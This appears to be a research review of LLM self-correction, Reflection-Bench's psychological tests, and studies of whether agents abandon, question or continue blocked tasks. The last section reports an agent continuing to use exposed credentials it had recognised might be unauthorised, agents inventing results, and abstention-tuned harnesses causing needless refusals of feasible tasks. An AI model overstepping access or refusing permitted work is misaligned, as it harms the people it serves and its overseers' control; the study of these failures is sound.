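In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then walked to desk 2 and tried to switch the lamp on there. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

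The evaluator uses different information for each task. In ALFWorld, the environment signals when a task is complete, and a rule ends any attempt that keeps repeating an action or takes more than 30 actions. For programming, the evaluator runs up to six tests that the model wrote itself. For HotpotQA's factual questions, it compares the agent's answer with the correct one, which a user would not normally have.

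### With and without the correct answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much such labels contribute by running the same kind of revision with and without them. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. With labels, the process stopped as soon as an answer was right, so the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. Without labels, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge, with five options per question) and HotpotQA.

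| Model and test | First answer | With labels | No labels, one round | No labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

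Labels raised accuracy in all six cases. Without labels, accuracy never rose above its starting level, and after two rounds it was lower in all six. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions in each of the first two tests and 100 in HotpotQA, so the drop from 82% to 80% amounts to four questions.

Some of the gain from self-correction with labels requires no reasoning. If a program replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers on CommonSenseQA with another option chosen at random, and guessed once more from the remaining options if that was also wrong, it would find the right option half the time. Accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by self-correcting with labels. The same procedure would have taken GPT-4 to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached.

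A plausible explanation for GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA without labels is that the wrong options often have some connection to the question, so a model that looks for problems with its answer can easily find a reason to switch. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept 74.7% of its answers through both rounds, and when it changed one, it made a right answer wrong more often than it corrected a wrong one.

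Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the experiments where Self-Refine succeeded. The task was to write sentences that used 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them. The requirement became clear only at the feedback step, when the model had to look for missing words. In their replication with the original prompts, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the initial answers used 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

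### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that these losses come from how researchers ask for the revision. In one of their examples, the model correctly chooses "field" when asked where to find a snake in tall grass. Told to "find problems" with its answer, it notes that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". When asked only to verify that the answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps "field".

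They also recommend a temperature of zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely next token instead of sampling one. With neutral prompts and zero temperature, revision raised four models' average accuracy over six tests by 0.6 to 1.1 points. With the "find problems" prompt, average accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points in three of the four.

Their counts for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA show where the difference comes from. Before revision, the model answered 927 of the 1,221 questions correctly, or 75.9%.

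| Prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | $k$ | $c$ | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Find problems" | 778 of 927 | 32 of 294 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 66.3% |
| Neutral | 916 of 927 | 12 of 294 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 76.0% |

The neutral prompt mainly made the model keep its original answers. The model changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones but also corrected fewer wrong ones, for a net gain of one question. If those rates held in later rounds, accuracy would level off at only about 77.5%, though this estimate is rough because it is based on 23 changed answers.

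Across all six tests, GPT-3.5 answered 38 more of the 3,498 questions correctly after revising with the neutral prompt. HotpotQA and a set of sports questions accounted for 27 of those 38, though together they had only 297 questions. On GSM8K, accuracy was slightly higher with the "find problems" prompt (78.2%) than with the neutral one (77.9%).

The evidence that self-correction works better at zero temperature comes largely from GPT-3.5, which lost 1.9 points on CommonSenseQA at a temperature of 1 and gained 0.1 at zero. GPT-4 showed no such clear trend. Huang and colleagues had also tested GPT-4-Turbo at zero temperature, with a prompt that told it the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and its accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 91.5% to 88.0%. Liu and colleagues reply that even the words "correct" and "incorrect" can influence a model. If so, the benefit of self-correction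 depends on small differences in wording.

Their largest gains came from the Qwen2.5 models and look suspicious. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but its first answers were much less accurate than those of the 3-billion version, which scored 85.2%. Even the "find problems" prompt raised the larger model to 86.2%. Its first answers probably had a fault, perhaps in their format, that almost any second attempt would fix. The reply therefore shows that revision doesn't have to lower accuracy, but gives only weak evidence that revision raises it.

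### Revising or voting

One round of this kind of revision takes three calls to the model, one each for the answer, the review and the new answer. A user could instead use the three calls to get independent answers and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues similarly compared majority voting with *multi-agent debate*, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revise their own. A single answer was right on 76.7% of GSM8K's problems.

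| Responses per problem | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a vote among the same number of responses. The researchers conclude that debate helps because it combines several answers, and that the criticism adds little.

This experiment doesn't test one model revising its own work, but the other results allow a rough comparison of revision with voting. When three calls were used for revision, GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% on GSM8K in Huang's experiment and 77.9% with Liu's neutral prompt, while a vote among three answers reached 82.5%. The GPT-3.5 versions and call lengths differed, but those differences are probably too small to explain a gap of five to seven points.

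The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using feedback it had been prompted to generate. The one-point gains from neutral prompts do little to change that finding. The survey concluded that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback, that large-scale fine-tuning can make it possible, and that a few tasks are exceptionally well suited to it. It also treats whether self-correction can improve on the best possible first answer as a separate question, and Self-Refine's word-list task shows why this matters.

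### Training a model to revise

A straightforward way to train self-correction is to fine-tune a model on cases where it fixed its own mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried two versions of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. STaR keeps only the model's successful revisions as training examples. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, as if the second were a revision of the first. They also trained models with added examples in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes.

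The researchers report changed answers as shares of all problems. Dividing by the number of right or wrong first answers gives $k$ and $c$:

| Model | First answer | Second answer | $k$ | $c$ | Break-even $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| STaR, with right–right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
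| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Pair-SFT, with right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No version of the model corrected more than about 12% of its mistakes. The training that helped did so almost entirely by raising $k$, much as the neutral prompts had. In the last row, self-correction no longer changed whether the model's answers were right.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is *distribution shift*. The examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes the mistakes the model makes. During training, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. The other is *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no edits.

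Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the first problem because the model practises on its current mistakes, but training can still collapse. If the reward counts right answers across both attempts, a model that answers correctly the first time and repeats its answer is rewarded twice without having to learn how to find mistakes.

SCoRe, a method for training models to correct their own answers, has two stages. In the first, the model is rewarded for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to the original model's, so it can improve only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. Training requires checking answers against the correct ones, but the trained model can revise without that check. In one example, it first gave 1 as the remainder when 192 is divided by 7. When asked to correct any error,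 it redid the calculation and got the correct answer, 3.

Revision raised the trained model's accuracy on mathematics by about 4.4 points, whereas it had lowered the original model's by 11.2. The headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between these two effects. Kumar and colleagues also report that, after this training, using some of a fixed number of samples for revisions works better than using them all for independent answers. Prompted revision lacked this advantage over independent answers at equal compute.

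### Revision while reasoning

Most frontier models now revise their answers before showing them. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, and the model can write and discard several provisional ones first. DeepSeek-R1's high recovery rate in Tsui's test suggests that this kind of training raises $c$ a great deal, but the test contains only errors, so it cannot measure $k$.

If a model is right 90% of the time and corrects 90% of its mistakes, revision lowers its accuracy only when it spoils more than 10% of its right answers. If the model corrects only 10% of its mistakes, that break-even point falls to 1.1%. The small models in Tsui's test of natural errors corrected no more than about 10% of their mistakes, so a correction rate measured on planted errors may be far too optimistic.

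Measuring both rates in a reasoning model requires recording the provisional answer before and after each revision. Counting words like "Wait" is not enough, because a model may write them and still keep the same answer. A model that has already revised while reasoning also has less to gain from being prompted to check again, because its higher accuracy raises the break-even point.

### Tests and tool errors

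An agent can often get evidence about its work before deciding whether to change it. Suppose a test flags a share $d$ of wrong solutions and a share $f$ of right ones, and the agent revises only what the test flags. If each revision repairs a wrong solution with probability $r$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,d\,r - a\,f\,s.$$

A perfect test flags every wrong solution and no right ones ($d=1$, $f=0$), so revision cannot lower accuracy. An agent that revises everything has $d=f=1$ and must rely on its own judgement to avoid making right solutions wrong.

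Reflexion's programming results show how much self-correction depends on the quality of the tests. GPT-4 alone solved about 80% of the problems in both HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. When it used Reflexion with tests it wrote itself, its accuracy rose to 91% on HumanEval but fell to 77% on MBPP.

| Set | Solution right when own tests pass | Solution right when own tests fail |
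|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99% | 40% |
| MBPP | 84% | 59% |

If these rates describe the first attempts, the tests flagged about 97% of the wrong solutions on HumanEval but only 33% on MBPP. The agent therefore submitted two thirds of its wrong MBPP solutions without revising them. Most of the MBPP solutions it did revise were already correct.

Shinn and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with parts of the method removed, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% alone and 68% with tests and reflection. With reflection but no tests it solved 52%, because it could not detect when its code already worked and kept editing it. With tests but no written reflection it stayed at 60%, so test results helped only when the model also wrote an explanation of the failure. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Kumar and colleagues cite a similar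 finding from a 2023 study by Olausson and colleagues, in which strong models failed to repair code when given test cases without the expected results.

An agent that knows when it has succeeded can also gain by simply trying again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. Reflection is therefore useful only if it does better than plain repetition, so Shinn and colleagues also gave the agent without reflection repeated attempts in ALFWorld. That agent stopped improving after the sixth or seventh attempt, while the agent with reflection completed 130 of the 134 tasks within twelve attempts, an advantage of about 22 percentage points. Both agents had the same number of attempts, though reflection took some additional computation. Both also stopped working on a task once the environment signalled that it was complete,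 so neither could turn a success into a failure.

On the simulated shopping site WebShop, the agent with reflection showed no sign of improvement after four attempts at 100 requests, despite feedback, and the researchers stopped the experiment. The agent failed to produce useful reflections, which the researchers attribute to the variety of searches the task demands.

More recent agents can also use their own confidence to decide when to revise. AUQ, which triggers a revision when confidence is low, corrected about four times as many failures on ALFWorld as it needed to break even. This is not purely intrinsic correction, because the agent sees the result of every action, and some of the gain may come from the extra samples the harness draws when confidence is low.

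Error messages from tools help agents correct only the mistakes that trigger them. A search with the wrong end date, as in the earlier email example, returns a normal list of customers, so the agent gets no signal to revise. Tests can catch such mistakes only if they cover the right case. In *FeatureArc*, the tests agents wrote for themselves barely predicted whether their work would pass the hidden tests, so those self-written tests would be almost useless for deciding what to revise.

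## Learning from feedback: the seven tests of Reflection-Bench

A failed test can help an agent fix its current work, but on a longer job the agent also has to learn from results what to do next time and notice when something it has learned no longer holds. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts seven psychological tests to measure these abilities in language models. The best models did well on several tests, but every model failed the one in which a reward switched between two options every two turns.

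### Reflection as a cycle

In most work on language models, reflection means rereading an answer and trying to improve it. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), for example, eight models invented questions for a psychological test, looked for faults in them and tried again.

Li, Wang and colleagues use "reflection" to mean a cycle in which an agent predicts what will happen and acts on the prediction. If the result differs from the prediction, the agent recalls what it did, considers what another choice would have brought, and revises its beliefs before predicting again. They call noticing a pattern across many rounds of this cycle *meta-reflection*.

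The unexpected result is external feedback, so a model could do well on these tests without being able to find faults by rereading its own work. Reflection-Bench gives the model only the result, and the model's later choices show whether it learned anything. Reflexion, by contrast, also prompts the model to write down what went wrong.

### The seven tests

Each test targets one ability in the cycle. All seven are text games in which earlier turns stay in the conversation. A *two-armed bandit* is a slot machine with two levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates.

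| Test and ability | Source in psychology | What the model sees and does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather prediction (prediction) | Studies of how people learn uncertain links between cues and outcomes | Sees today's weather and a sensor reading, and predicts tomorrow's weather | How closely its predictions match the true probabilities |
| Card sorting (decision-making) | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test of mental flexibility | Matches a card to one of four by an unstated rule, and learns only whether it was right | Share of correct matches |
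| Oddball (perception) | Studies of the brain's response to a rare tone among repeated ones | Comments on eight sentences, one of which is off the topic | Similarity of its comments to an expression of surprise |
| N-back (memory) | Tests of working memory | Sees letters one at a time and judges whether each matches the one two steps earlier | Share of correct answers |
| Two-choice gambling (counterfactual thinking) | Iowa Gambling Task, used with patients who have damage to the front of the brain | Picks one of four decks, sees the gain or loss, and may then pick again | Sensible switches and total earnings |
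| Reversal learning (belief updating) | Studies of how people adapt when rewards change | Chooses between arms that pay 80% and 20% of the time and swap halfway through | How closely its choices match the true probabilities |
| Meta-bandit (meta-reflection) | A new test, based on reversal learning | Chooses between an arm that always pays and one that never does, which swap every two trials | None; the researchers inspected the pattern of rewards |

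In the weather test, one sensor reading means a 90% chance that the weather will stay the same, and the other means a 90% chance that it will change. The card-sorting rule is shape for 12 trials, then colour, then number, and the sequence repeats.

One oddball passage describes the Great Wall of China and includes a sentence about the potassium in bananas. The prompt calls only for short comments, so a model that detects the banana sentence but doesn't mention it gets a low score. This may be why o1-preview, one of the best models overall, had one of the lowest oddball scores.

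The second choice in the gambling test changes the game more than it seems to. In the original task, two decks have large gains but lose money in the long run, and people have to learn to avoid them. One of these, deck B, pays \$100 each time but has a 10% chance of a \$1,250 loss, so it loses \$25 per pick on average. The best deck, D, gains \$30. If a player who keeps its first choice also keeps the result it has just seen, it can pick B, keep the \$100 nine times in ten, and switch to D after a loss. That earns

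$$0.9\times100+0.1\times30=93$$

dollars per trial on average, compared with about \$48 for starting with D. A model that keeps returning to the "bad" deck may therefore be playing well.

### Results for 16 models

Li, Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 with up to three prompts. Under the first, the model had to give only its choice. Under the second, it could answer in any format, and under the third, it had to think step by step. They left out the third prompt for the reasoning models because the replies would have been too long.

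Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 68.78, when it worked step by step. Seven models scored above 60 with their best prompt, eight scored between 50 and 60, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, scored below 50. These averages exclude the meta-bandit. The table compares three models with random play, which the researchers simulated a million times for each suitable test.

| Test | Random play | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | o1-preview, choice only | Qwen2.5-7B, step by step |
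|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather prediction | 51.8 | 85.4 | 60.3 | 43.2 |
| Card sorting | 61.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 48.6 |
| Oddball | – | 52.9 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| N-back | 48.1 | 90.4 | 100 | 43.3 |
| Two-choice gambling | 2.5 | 44.0 | 58.4 | 38.1 |
| Reversal learning | 56.5 | 57.6 | 74.4 | 63.2 |
| Reported average | – | 68.8 | 66.6 | 44.5 |

(Claude's six scores in the table average 68.6, slightly below the reported figure.)

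A model's average score is a poor measure of any one ability. Claude had the highest average, but its reversal-learning score was close to that of random play and below that of the smallest model. Random play's own score also varies widely between tests, from fewer than 3 points for gambling to more than 50 for weather prediction.

No model did significantly better than random play on all five tests with a simulated baseline. Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did so on weather prediction, and neither did on reversal learning. The random-play score of 61.8 on card sorting is hard to explain, because guessing among four cards should be right about a quarter of the time, but the conclusion holds without that test.

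### Sorting by shape

The models kept sorting by shape after the rule had changed. Their average accuracy was 80% in the first block, when shape was the rule, then 44% for colour and 26% for number. It rose to 76% when shape returned, then fell to 47% and 45% in the next two blocks.

If each card's features are independent, the card with the right shape also has the right colour or number a quarter of the time. A player who always sorted by shape would then be right in

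$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\times\tfrac14 = \tfrac12$$

of all trials. When the prompt asked for the choice alone, 14 of the 16 models scored below 50%. Writing out its reasoning raised Claude's score from 47.9% to 81.3%, so at least some of the persistence depends on how the model answers.

The instructions probably matter too. The Reflection-Bench prompt refers to "the matching rule" and never mentions that it may change. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told players that the rule could change, but not when or how. They tested five models and 120 people. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than the people did, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many.

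The hint may not explain the whole improvement, because the two studies also differed in other ways. In the later one, the rule changed only after eight correct answers in a row, and each prompt listed the earlier choices and results. Four of the five models still made more errors by following an old rule than errors of other kinds. But the shape result from Reflection-Bench is weak evidence that these models cannot adapt to a new rule.

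### A reward that changes sides every two trials

Li, Wang and colleagues found that most models approached the meta-bandit with a simple reactive rule: stay with an arm after a win and switch after a loss. Suppose the left arm (L) pays first and the player starts there:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that pays | L | L | R | R | L | L | R | R |
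| Player's choice | L | L | L | R | R | L | L | R |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first block, the player loses the first trial of every block and wins the second. Over 20 blocks, it wins 21 of 40 trials, or 20 if its first guess is wrong. Choosing at random would also win 20 on average, as would always choosing the left arm.

A player who sees the pattern can choose the opposite of the arm that gave the reward two trials earlier. A player who takes eight trials to work this out loses trials 3, 5 and 7 and wins the other 37. None of the 16 models found the pattern. All kept making errors through all 20 blocks, some at regular intervals and some irregularly.

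The reactive rule is sensible when a player cannot predict the swaps. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), 32 people played a similar game in which one of two options always gave a reward, and the options swapped roles from time to time. That study treats the reactive rule as the best strategy, and people switched after 96% of unrewarded choices. The meta-bandit prompt mentions neither swaps nor a pattern, and Li, Wang and colleagues tested no people, so it is unknown how many would have noticed the pattern.

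Language models also do not always follow the rule. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on two arms that were equally likely to give a reward, so switching gained nothing on average. With the least random sampling settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

### "Hard" settings that can be easier

Reflection-Bench has a second group of settings meant to be harder. For the meta-bandit, the arms swap every four trials instead of every two. With $n$ trials in each of 20 blocks, a player who uses the reactive rule wins

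$$20(n-1)$$

trials, plus one if its first guess is right. For $n=4$, that is 60 or 61 of 80, about three quarters. The pattern may be harder to spot because it takes longer to repeat, but a model that never spots it wins far more often.

A better score would be the share of the 19 swaps that the player anticipates. The reactive rule scores zero at both settings, and a player who knows the pattern scores close to 100%. The problem doesn't affect the published averages, which leave out the meta-bandit.

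The hard setting of card sorting also helps learners more, because each rule lasts 15 trials instead of 12. A player who needs two errors to find each new rule would be right 87% of the time instead of 83%.

The weather test's scoring penalizes players for always predicting the more likely outcome, even though this strategy produces the most correct predictions. The score compares how often a player makes that prediction (100%) with the outcome's true probability, which is 90% at the easy setting and 80% at the hard one. If the largest possible errors are 0.9 and 0.8, this player scores 89 at the easy setting and only 75 at the hard one, although it has nothing left to learn.

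Reversal learning has the same problem, and there it favours the reactive rule. Leave aside the trials just after the swap, and take 0.8 as the largest possible error. A player who always chooses the better arm wins 80% of the time and scores 75. With the reactive rule, a player chooses the better arm on 80% of trials and wins only

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$$

of the time, but scores about 84, because its choices match the probabilities. The habit that fails in the meta-bandit therefore earns a high score here.

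When models gave only their choices, the average score across five tests fell for 15 of the 16 models at the hard settings. Li, Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark will stay useful as models improve. Some of the decline surely reflects greater difficulty, since o1-preview fell from 100% to 42% in n-back when it had to compare each letter with the one four steps earlier. But a lower average does not show that every test became harder.

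### Familiar games with new numbers

Models have probably seen descriptions of these tests in training. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that this helps little, because a user can change the probabilities, the number of trials or the interval between swaps. A description of the card-sorting test also doesn't include the rule that applies at a given moment.

Their evidence comes from Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) made by training Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. If exposure to such experiments were enough to raise scores, Centaur should have scored higher than the original Llama, but at the easy settings it averaged 46.3 and Llama averaged 55.2.

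This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, including their mistakes, rather than to win. A model that always predicts "the same choice as last time" will be right about most human choices in a reversal game, but may never switch when it plays the game itself. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur predicted choices in such a game better than Llama did but adapted less well when it played, and in some runs never switched. Its low scores on Reflection-Bench may therefore come from this training, in which case they are little evidence of whether familiarity with the tests helps.

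Changing the numbers protects against memorised answers but not against a memorised strategy. A model that recognises the card-sorting test can expect the rule to change, even though the prompt does not mention that it will.

### From games to agent work

Reflection-Bench covers little of what the other benchmarks in this report measure. None of its tests requires a model to estimate its confidence or to find and repair a fault in an earlier answer. In the gambling test, the model can choose again, but only after seeing whether its first choice lost money. Like Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw questions, the tests also record only what a model chooses, so they cannot separate poor monitoring from poor control.

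Tests borrowed from psychology may also measure something different in a language model. N-back measures working memory in people because they must remember the letters, but the letters remain in a model's context. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weak models' errors were consistent with doing a different task, such as comparing each letter with the previous one. Mid-level models began with the correct task but drifted into a different one. A low score may therefore mean a model misunderstood or lost track of the instructions.

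A later and larger set of tests casts doubt on the ability labels. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared them with published human results. They grouped the tests by the ability each was designed to measure, such as working memory, and checked whether a model's scores on the other tests in a group helped predict its score on a given one. Grouping by ability did not reliably improve the predictions, and 15% of random groupings did at least as well. Reflection-Bench has only one test for each ability, so the same check is not possible there. A low meta-bandit score shows that a model missed one pattern, but it does not show that the model lacks a general ability for meta-reflection.

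CogBattery also includes confidence ratings. Models' ratings distinguished right from wrong answers less well (an AUROC of 0.57) than people's did (0.71). CogBattery tested no closed models, and the published Reflection-Bench scores appear to include no models newer than early 2025, so it is unknown how current frontier models would do on either.

The biggest gap is between the games and real work. An agent may have to notice that a command that worked all morning now fails because someone changed the project. This resembles reversal learning, but the agent has to find the relevant result in pages of output, and no one has set the task out for it as a game with two options. Li, Wang and colleagues describe the link to realistic settings as an open question. To establish it, researchers would need to show that Reflection-Bench scores predict how well agents recover from such changes, even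 after accounting for the model's general ability.

*BenchTrace* (2026) comes closer to agent work by testing models on records of agents doing tasks such as web shopping and travel planning. A model has to detect that something went wrong, find where, and explain why. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B got detection wrong in only 6% of cases, but each got all three parts right in fewer than 30%. If nearly all the records contain an error, a model could do well at detection by always reporting one, so the figure for all three parts is more informative.

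## Whether agents act on what they know about their limits

An agent that notices a command has stopped working still has to decide whether to stop, ask for help or hand the task over. Agents often do none of these, even after writing down what is wrong. Some also make the opposite mistake and abandon correct work because a user complains about it.

### Two kinds of limit

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen and colleagues call a limit a matter of *feasibility* if it depends only on the task and its environment. For example, no agent can recover eleven deleted records if only five ever existed. If all eleven existed but the agent cannot work out how to read the damaged file, the limit is the agent's ability, and another agent might still succeed.

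A single estimate of success mixes the two:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{feasible}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{feasible})$$

An agent might give itself a 30% chance of success because it doubts its skill or because it doubts that the records exist. If it doubts that the records exist, it should first find out how many there were. That would not help an agent that doubts its skill, which might do better to pass the job to a stronger agent. The contract experiment, in which models mostly followed their own estimates, involved only doubts about skill, because every problem had a solution.

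### Blocked tasks and feasible ones

Chen and colleagues made their blocked tasks by changing the request or environment of feasible ones. They made 96 from the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 96 from the retail part of τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated shop customer. The blocked tasks are of three kinds:

| Kind | What blocks the task | When the agent can find out | Retail example |
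|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | Something necessary is missing, or the system doesn't support the operation | From the request or the starting state | The customer wants to exchange an item that is not in the order |
| Ambiguous | The requirements conflict or leave out something essential | From the request | The customer wants to modify an item but keep the order cancellable |
| Trap | The data looks usable but hides an obstacle | Only after starting work | The order turns out to belong to someone else |

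With a trap, the agent is right to begin and wrong to continue once it has seen the obstacle. Each run on a blocked task has to pass four gates:

1. The agent identifies the real obstacle.
2. It does not invent a result.
3. It formally abandons the task, which on Terminal-Bench means writing a file called infeasible.md.
4. It gives the correct reason for abandoning it.

The agent ran on GPT-5.5 and had instructions for abandoning a task, but it met the full standard in only 26 of the 54 Terminal-Bench tasks where it had identified the obstacle. Chen and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face as a real case of the same kind. In that attack, an OpenAI agent acknowledged that using exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

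The full standard also requires that the agent itself wrote the abandonment. To show why, the researchers built a harness that inspected the environment and could write the file on the agent's behalf. It produced valid abandonments in 53 of the 64 Terminal-Bench tasks, which would have scored 83% on the third gate. The agent had written none of them, so the score with the authorship check was zero. The harness's success is not evidence that the agent can act on what it notices, though a user might be happy with such a harness.

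### Tuning for abstention alone

Scoring an agent only on blocked tasks would reward it for giving up too readily. To see how much this matters, Chen and colleagues ran two searches for a better harness, leaving the model's weights unchanged. One search rewarded only correct abstention on blocked tasks, while the other also rewarded completing feasible tasks. In each of eight rounds, a second GPT-5.5 agent proposed three changes to the prompts and control code, and the search kept the harness with the highest score.

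| Tasks | Goal of tuning | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Feasible tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, used for tuning | Abstention | 45.3% → 93.8% | – |
| Terminal-Bench, used for tuning | Both | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Retail, used for tuning | Abstention | 42.2% → 60.9% | – |
| Retail, used for tuning | Both | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |
| Retail, new | Abstention | 25.0% → 25.0% | 59.4% → 28.1% |

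On the new retail tasks, tuning for abstention did not improve results on blocked tasks and more than halved the share of feasible tasks solved. The harness tuned for both goals handled 31.3% of the blocked tasks and solved 59.4% of the feasible ones. It handled only two more of the 32 blocked tasks than the one tuned only for abstention, and each task was run once, so the difference may be due to chance.

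The agent did not formally refuse any of the 32 new feasible tasks under either harness, so the abstention-tuned harness must have made it worse at the tasks in some other way. The study does not establish how. On Terminal-Bench, the same kind of tuning did lead to some needless refusals. Over three runs of 45 feasible tasks, the agent abandoned 4.4% with the abstention-tuned harness and 0.7% with the other.

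Part of the gain on the tuning tasks is luck, because each search kept the best of about 25 scores, each measured with a single run per task. If 25 harnesses all had a true score of 45%, the highest measured score on 64 tasks would be up to about 12 points above that. The 48-point gain on Terminal-Bench is much too large to be explained by luck alone, but a good part of the 19-point gain on retail could be luck, which would fit its failure to carry over. Nobody has tested whether the Terminal-Bench gain carries over to new blocked tasks.

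Traps were the hardest kind of task. None of the retail harnesses handled any of the 11 new ones, so the abstention-tuned harness's eight successes all came from the 21 tasks whose obstacle was visible earlier.

The researchers also asked the agent, without letting it act, how likely each new retail task was to be feasible. Tuning for abstention raised the AUROC of these estimates from 0.63 to 0.86, yet the agent still handled only 8 of the 32 blocked tasks correctly. Its better estimates did not lead to better decisions during the work. However, the agent may never have judged feasibility in the same way while working.

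### Asking for the missing information

Many blocked tasks become feasible once someone answers a question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether coding agents ask such questions. They added three to five gaps to each of 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD. In one task, a user wants to count "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". About 42% of the gaps are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

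The agent has a tool for asking a person questions. A language model, Llama 3.3, runs the tool and compares each question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question matches a gap, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A sensible question that Llama fails to match therefore counts as irrelevant.

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so the benchmark also penalizes irrelevant questions. Its score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of gaps the agent resolves) and precision (the share of its questions that match a gap). An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

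The table shows the result for database tasks, then for software tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passes.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it has to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0%; 67.3% | 5.3%; 2.0% | 14.0%; 23.5% | 55.3%; 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0%; 67.3% | 17.3%; 1.3% | 22.7%; 27.0% | 54.3%; 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7%; 84.7% | 35.3%; 5.3% | 59.2%; 36.2% | 35.6%; 47.5% |
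| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7%; 69.1% | 39.3%; 9.4% | 61.2%; 34.6% | 54.3%; 26.3% |

The fall in solved tasks makes the agents look worse at asking than they are, because an agent can almost never pass a task without resolving every gap. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each gap, independently of the others, would resolve all four in a typical task only 14% of the time. Recall, the share of gaps resolved, is the fairer measure, but it is still poor, with no model reaching even 40% on the software tasks.

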